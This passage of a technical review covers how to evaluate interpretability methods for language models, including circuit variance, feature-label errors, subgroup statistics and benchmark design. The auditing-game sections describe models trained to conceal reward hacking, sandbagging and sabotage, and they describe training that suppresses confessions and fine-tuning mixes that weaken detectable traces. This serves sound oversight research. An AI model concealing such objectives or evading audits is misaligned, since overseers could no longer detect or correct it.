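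The paper compared 136 pairs of prompt variants across four tasks. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs this was true in only one direction, and in seven it was true in neither. To avoid counting noise as failure, the researchers drew two random resamples of each variant's 200 test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. They set the noise floor at the 95th percentile of the differences between the two scores, and counted a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

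This procedure accounts for random variation in the test prompts but not in the search for the circuit. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant shared only 58% of their combined connections, so a new search might also change the faithfulness score. Such a change is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, but it could explain a shortfall of 5.9 points, against a floor of 5.3, in one of the seven two-way failures.

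Good scores in every subgroup don't prove that the model uses a single mechanism, either. In Llama 3.1, a circuit found on arithmetic scored −0.17 on entity binding, and an entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, and nearly all its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. Testing each task's circuit on the other task revealed the separate mechanisms, which the mixed circuit's scores on each task would not show.

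*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates for the same task trigger different circuits, and argues that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the possible templates are unlimited. This conclusion follows only if new templates keep producing new circuits. In the paper's example of subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, so a few circuits might cover most templates.

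### Feature labels with hidden exceptions

A feature label that is accurate in one language can also be wrong in another. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that seemed to be active on "living room" in English but not in other languages. A classifier that relied on the feature failed when the researchers translated the prompts into French. Testing only on English passages would not have revealed the problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered, and found that these features transferred inconsistently between datasets. Probes on the original activations also varied widely, so the problem isn't unique to sparse autoencoders.

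Evaluators miss some exceptions when they judge each feature by itself. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that respond to different, arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms. Each looks like a clean "mathematics" feature, and only comparing them shows that neither covers the whole concept. Kim and colleagues also point out that a single score doesn't distinguish between different causes of failure. Rewriting the label helps if it leaves out a pattern that the feature follows, but not if the feature has no coherent pattern to describe.

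Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a nearly perfect average can hide a large error. Researchers usually score sparse autoencoders by the share of variance they reproduce, but language models produce a few extremely large activations, which can put nearly all the variance along a single direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lay outside that direction, and the autoencoder missed 33% of it. The missed portion is 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.04% of the total variance, so the published score would be 99.96%.

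The same study shows why evaluators should score important features separately. Delisle and Tan had one language model write labels and another use them to predict when features were active. For 100 random features of GPT-2, the average AUROC was 0.753, but for the 100 features whose removal did the most damage it was 0.470, no better than guessing. When the two language models swapped roles, the gap shrank, with averages of 0.714 and 0.665. Important features also had worse labels in the three larger Pythia models and Qwen, but not in Llama. Scoring only a random sample, as evaluators usually do, would have overstated the quality of the labels for the features researchers most want to understand.

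### Choosing the subgroups in advance

Evaluators should choose subgroups before they see any scores, and should have a reason to expect a difference. The results so far suggest these:

| Subgroup | How to divide the cases | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | By the answer key | The AI judge scored 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones |
| Domain | By source or subject | On wrong answers, the judge ranged from 0.604 to 0.880 |
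| Trace length | Into thirds, with limits set on separate data | The number of steps alone scored 0.622 on right answers |
| Cue type | By the kind of hint | With one grader, Young's acknowledgement rates ranged from 35.5% to 79.4% |
| Prompt form | By template, position or language | One circuit fell from 0.93 to 0.27 |
| Rarity | By expected frequency in real use | A group of 4% can fail completely behind an average of 95% |

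Combining all these divisions would leave too few cases in each group. Two levels of correctness, four domains, three lengths, five cues and two levels of rarity already make 240 combinations, so the 1,303 traces in FaithCoT-Bench would average about five per combination. It is better to report each division separately and add only the few combinations that matter for the intended use, such as wrong answers within each domain.

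Evaluators need to oversample rare groups. A random test set of 100 cases would contain about four of the rare cases from the opening example. If the method failed on all four, its true success rate on rare cases could still be as high as 60% at the 95% confidence level. If it failed on 40 out of 40, that limit would fall to 9%. Evaluators who collect 400 rare and 600 ordinary cases can measure both groups well, then weight the two success rates by 4% and 96% to get the average for normal use.

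### Reporting the worst subgroup without false alarms

Evaluators should report the worst subgroup's score next to the average, with the subgroup's number of cases and a confidence interval. They can compute the interval with a bootstrap, by drawing a new sample from the cases with replacement, recomputing the score, repeating this a few thousand times, and taking the middle 95% of the results. If several cases share a question, they aren't independent, so the evaluator should draw whole questions instead of individual cases. Angdembay and colleagues had about 3.8 traces per question, but drawing whole questions barely changed the interval for the judge in their data.

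A low score in the worst of many subgroups may be due to chance. Suppose a method has a 95% chance of being right on each case, and an evaluator divides the test into 20 separate groups of 40 cases. The chance that at least one group scores 87.5% or lower is about 63%. The ordinary confidence interval for the lowest-scoring group would be misleading, because the evaluator picked that group for its low score.

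A shuffling test allows for this:

1. Calculate how far each subgroup falls below the rest, divided by the standard error of the gap. Without this division, small groups would look worst too often.
2. Record the largest of these values.
3. Shuffle the subgroup labels among the cases and find the largest value again.
4. Repeat the shuffling 999 times and calculate the p-value with the earlier permutation-test formula.

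Angdembay and colleagues used the same idea for their probes. They had picked the best layer of each model after seeing the results, so they also picked the best layer for every shuffled version. Llama's probe for right answers had an apparently good AUROC of 0.759, but its p-value was 0.19. Qwen's had a lower AUROC of 0.701 but a p-value of 0.014, with 48 unfaithful traces compared with Llama's 26.

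For a short list of planned comparisons, a Holm correction is simpler. With m tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. Angdembay and colleagues say they specified two transfer tests in advance, one for each model, so Llama's p-value of 0.017 became 0.034. If they had counted all seven of their reported tests of transfer from mathematics problems to human labels, it would have become 0.12. Their positive result therefore depends on fixing the list beforehand, and evaluators should publish a dated list of their planned tests.

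Unexpected subgroups are still worth looking for, since nobody can foresee every failure. An evaluator can search freely in one half of the data, write down the worst pattern found there, and test only that pattern in the other half. If the suspected group is too small to test this way, the evaluator can collect more cases of that kind.

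## Designing a more demanding evaluation

Rare cases usually lower benchmark scores, but so do wrong labels and vague questions. A harder test measures faithfulness better only if passing it requires information available nowhere except in the model's computation.

### Useful and useless difficulty

In the film-review benchmark, moving each rating to a random position would stop a method from succeeding by always highlighting the last item. But a method could still score 100% by highlighting whatever looks like a rating, without using the classifier. It would be better to add a second classifier that produces the same verdicts from the adjectives. The right explanation for a review would then depend on which classifier produced the verdict. A method that ignores the classifiers has to give the same explanation for both, so it can be right at most half the time, while a faithful method can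 still score 100%.

Wrong labels lower scores too, but they make methods harder to tell apart. If a share e of the labels on a set of yes/no questions is wrong, a method that is right with probability a has an expected score of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect method scores 80% and a method that is right 90% of the time scores 74%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so an evaluator needs about 770 cases per method, instead of about 70, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

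Vague questions make graders disagree. If evaluators ask why a model refused a request, one grader may accept "its safety training" and another may expect the exact phrase that triggered the refusal. A low score could then result from the vague question rather than an unfaithful explanation.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and investigators who don't know what it is examine the model and report what they find. The first team knows the right answer because it planted the behaviour, and the investigators can't look it up in a published analysis.

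Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They had trained their model to conceal its objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores from the training process in ways its designers didn't intend. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams found the objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

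A person can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes giving the same game to agents, which are language models that choose and use tools over many steps. The agents could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

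A single agent won 13% of the time. The agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time. The improvement therefore required only more attempts and a way to recognise the right finding, not better agents.

Anthropic calls interpretability tools and training-data search key to winning this game. It acknowledges that it developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so the results may not carry over to other models. Training-data search is a further problem when such a game is used to test explanations, because an investigator who reads about the planted behaviour in the training documents doesn't need to learn anything about the model's computation.

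Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game about models that deliberately do badly on tests. They had ten models and one team of investigators, so they couldn't estimate how often each technique would succeed. Several techniques, including sparse autoencoders and probes, looked promising only after the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. Someone who knows the answer can keep trying analyses until one fits, and Taylor and colleagues warn that these later results aren't strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game.

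A game also needs some benign models, because an auditor who reports a problem in every model will catch all the bad ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. An auditor who knew there were three saboteurs and picked at random would get the same result one time in ten. The saboteurs also were not trained to conceal their behavior, so the result is weak evidence about models that do.

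### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to compare auditing tools on many models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and praising the work of Anthropic researchers but not of other people. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways:

- Some models learned from demonstrations, which were 3,000 conversations showing the behaviour mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
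- Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that, when asked, the models trained on documents confessed about 51% of the time and those trained on demonstrations about 9%. To teach concealment, they collected confessions and had a language model rewrite them to reveal nothing. They trained half the models on the rewritten answers and on conversations showing the planted behaviour. They trained the other half on the same material plus the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, using a method called KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation). This cut the confession rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively. Two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of teaching concealment give four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

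The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each investigation, it wrote 25,000 tokens while examining a model and then made ten guesses. A language model judged whether any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations and about 291 million tokens, not counting the tools' output.

Wrong guesses carry no penalty, so an agent could sometimes succeed by listing ten common complaints about chatbots, including flattery. An evaluator should measure how often such a list succeeds before drawing strong conclusions from the absolute success rates. Comparing tools is more informative because every agent got ten guesses.

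| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts supplied | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with varied prompts supplied | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with varied prompts supplied | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, but the agent had to think of the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
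| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's activations. A second language model supplied varied prompts for them, and this help mattered a lot. When agents had to think of their own prompts for continuing raw text, in two-thirds of the runs they never used the technique.

### Where interpretability tools helped

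Five of the tools read or changed activations. They helped most on models trained on documents with the simpler concealment training, where they raised average success from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations. But with KTO, they lowered the average by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on demonstrations.

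The 6.7-point gain comes from 14 models, six of which Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop the tools. For one of those six, a model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders and 14 of 16 with activation oracles. Going from 1 run to 14 on this behaviour alone raises a tool's average over the 14 behaviours by 5.8 points. But developing the tools on some of the test models can't fully explain the gain, because the tools hardly helped on models trained on demonstrations, six of which had also been used for development.

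Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool reveals useful evidence but the agent still fails. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers, sparse autoencoders found features for the format of programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The honesty direction often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted effort on these false admissions.

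A low success rate can therefore mean either that the tool's output is wrong or that the agent misused correct output. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better with the same tools. To test faithfulness, evaluators should score the tool's output directly as well as the investigation that uses it.

The reverse problem is that an agent can find a hidden behaviour without any explanation of the computation. When the model that favours Anthropic researchers had to write a user's message, it often invented a user from Anthropic, which revealed part of its training data. That was enough to lead the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. None of the interpretability tools helped with this behaviour.

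### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Activations can give away the training data too. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 random web texts that have nothing to do with the subject.
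2. For each of the first five tokens, calculate the average difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer.
3. Turn this difference into words with Patchscopes, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary prompts.

For one baking model, the researchers did not choose text for its connection with cakes in the first step, but Patchscopes still produced "Culinary" as the most likely word. When they added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about a method for baking cakes.

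They then had a GPT-5 agent work out what each model had learned, and a language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Results from activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
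| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is a much larger advantage for interpretability than any in AuditBench, but Minder and colleagues present it as a warning about the test models. The kind of broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no such traces. An auditing tool could therefore do very well on models with a planted behaviour and fail on a model whose habits came from varied training. Hiding the original model from investigators is not enough to solve the problem, because on two models the agent did about as well when it compared the fine-tuned version with one from before chat training.

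Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always making words about cakes more probable. They tested this by replacing the activation's component along the average difference with its value in the original model. All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third became slightly worse on ordinary text, but no more than after similar replacements in unrelated directions.

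The main remedy they tried was to mix ordinary web text into the training data. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents already weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. Training on fewer documents had the same drawback, and blocking the relevant concepts during training helped only a little.

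An evaluator who mixes in ordinary text should therefore check how strongly the model still shows the planted behaviour, since the audit may become harder only because there is less to find. AuditBench's results fit this explanation, as its interpretability tools helped little with models whose training included an equal number of ordinary conversations. However, those models also learned from demonstrations instead of documents, so the mixing may not be the cause.

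### Models that are right for fragile reasons

Another way to make a test harder is to use models that nobody trained to have a particular fault. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), participants receive a mathematics problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model would still succeed if the problem changed. The models are leading entries from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems compete on problems at the level of school olympiads.

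Mathematicians write each problem as a template with a short program that calculates the answer. For a triangle problem, the organisers can change the side lengths and still know the answer. They can also rename variables, add irrelevant information, introduce typing errors, or remove a premise so that the problem has no solution. GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after a rewording, and Qwen3.5's accuracy on another fell from 60% to 20% after a distraction was added. These examples were chosen to show that the changes can work, so they don't represent average effects.

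The reference answer is "not robust" if the model fails on most of the altered versions and "robust" otherwise. A model that fails on four versions out of ten therefore counts as robust, although the organisers describe the task as predicting whether the model will succeed on all of them. The organisers plan to leave out unclear cases, which makes the labels more reliable but the test less like real use.

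The score is the share of correct predictions. The private test uses 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases. The cases are not independent, because some problems are probably fragile for every model. If labels for the same problem had a correlation of 0.5, the 240 cases would provide about as much information as 53 independent ones.

Several safeguards make it harder to win without solving the task:

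- Submissions run on the organisers' computers with no internet connection, and each team can submit only a limited number of times.
- Teams may not train on extra labelled data for the kinds of change used in the final validation set.
- Ranked teams must submit a technical report, and the organisers check that they followed the rules.
- The final report will give separate results for each model and kind of change, and for published and unpublished problems.

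In early tests on one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, give or take about 8 points, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, give or take about 10. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the probe may be no better than guessing. Štefánik and colleagues plan to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026.

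A high score in this competition won't necessarily show that a method can explain a model's computation. The rules allow behavioural statistics, and each submission gets an hour per problem on eight processors. A team could apparently reword the problem, run the model again and see whether the answer changed. That would be a sensible way to check a model before using it, but it doesn't involve examining the model's internals. The competition can show the value of internal signals only if the organisers compare methods that use them with a behavioural method like this one, under the same computing budget.

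### Keeping the answers secret

A sealed test set prevents developers from tuning their methods to the answers, but running the test can take a lot of work. One example is First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems in mathematics. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) describes how the organisers encrypted the solutions and gave participants a week. The rules required all mathematical ideas to come from the AI, but OpenAI's models worked alongside human mathematicians, and outsiders could not check whether they had followed this rule. For the second set, according to a 2026 report in Nature, the organisers ran the models themselves and had 30 mathematicians vet the answers.

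Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the labels. The mix-up in FaithCoT-Bench's documentation was found because the data were public. One compromise is to publish each test set when a new one replaces it. Each replacement requires new cases and labels, and the organisers have to run some of the same methods on both sets to find out whether the new one is harder.

New inputs are often not enough to test faithfulness. The private test set in MIB uses new names and objects for the IOI task, but a developer who has read about the name-mover heads still knows what to look for. A stricter test would use a mechanism that developers have never seen, so the evaluators would have to build or train a new model and confirm that it works as intended. AuditBench used six of its 14 behaviours for tool development, which left eight that the designers hadn't tuned their tools on. But the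 full list is now public, and future agents may learn it in training. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has also announced an open copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game, which lets other researchers repeat the experiment but makes the model much less useful for a blind test.

Before releasing a benchmark, evaluators should also hire an outside team to game it. The team would get the public materials and try to score well with explanations that contain no information about the model. Its best score becomes the new floor. This takes a few weeks of skilled work, and a successful attack may force the evaluators to redesign the metric. A failed attack is only limited evidence that the benchmark is hard to game, because developers who compete for years will try more tricks than a team can in a few weeks.

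### A worked specification for a hint test

In the usual hint test, a model that always says it followed the hint scores 100%. The version below adds cases where the hint made no difference. Suppose a prompt contains a professor's opinion that the answer is B, and the model answers B and writes that it reached B independently. That claim is false if the model would have answered A without the professor's opinion, and true if it would have answered B anyway. The prompt and answer are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the reasoning to tell them apart.

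Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The specification therefore starts with a claim that further runs of the model could disprove. Its numbers are suggestions for testing one model.

| Item | Specification | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The reasoning shows whether the answer would have been different without the hint | Graders who mark different things |
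| Reference | Use only questions where the model gives the same usual answer in at least 19 of 20 runs without a hint. A case is dependent if the model follows hints for two other options in at least 15 of 20 runs each. It is independent if the model keeps its usual answer in at least 19 of 20 runs, both with a hint for that answer and with a hint for another | Switches that happen by chance |
| Interventions | Add, remove or redirect the hint and change nothing else. Keep half of the hint types secret | Effects of other changes to the prompt, and training on known hints |
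| Controls | A guesser that sees the question, hint and answer but no reasoning; reasoning by another model told to justify the same answer; the best result of a two-week attack | High scores without information about the model |
| Graders | Two language models from different developers, and two people who label 200 cases without knowing which kind each one is | A lenient or biased grader |
| Subgroups | Right and wrong answers in equal numbers within each kind of case; separate results by subject and hint type | Detecting errors instead of dependence, and failures that the average hides |
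| Sample size | 500 dependent and 500 independent cases, each from a different question | Differences due to chance |
| Pass mark | The lower end of the 95% interval lies at least halfway from floor to ceiling with both automatic graders, and the reasoning admits the hint in at least 70% of dependent cases | Passing by luck, or by rarely admitting anything |
| Retirement | Replace the test when the five best models are within 3 points of the ceiling, when 20,000 questions yield fewer than 500 cases of either kind, or after one year | Saturation, models that ignore hints, and leaked answers |

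The score averages two rates: how often the reasoning cites the hint in dependent cases, and how often it doesn't in independent ones. A model that always cites the hint scores 50%, because it gets 100% on the dependent cases and 0% on the independent ones. A model that never cites it also scores 50%. With 500 cases of each kind, the test has a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference between models that score 80% and 85%. Each model needs its own cases, because a hint that affects one model's answer may not affect another's.

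The ceiling is below 100%. The rule in the table accepts a question even if the model gives the hinted answer in 1 of 20 runs without the hint and 15 of 20 with it, so up to about 7% of the dependent cases could be accidents. Evaluators can estimate the true share by repeating the runs for 100 accepted questions. They can estimate grader errors by having graders score texts written to plainly admit or deny dependence. If the ceiling is 95% and the best control scores 58%, the halfway point is 76.5%. With a margin of error of about 2.5 points, a model would then need about 79% to pass.

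Most of the model runs go toward finding suitable questions. If evaluators start with 10,000 questions and try each one three times without a hint and three times with a hint for another answer, they need 60,000 answers. If 2,000 questions look promising, 60 further runs on each bring the total to 180,000, and half of the 2,000 would have to qualify. The hardest cases to find will be those where the model's answer is wrong but independent of the hint, because the model has to be confidently wrong and also ignore a hint that points elsewhere. If there are too few of these cases, evaluators should report right and wrong answers separately rather than fill the gap with easier cases.
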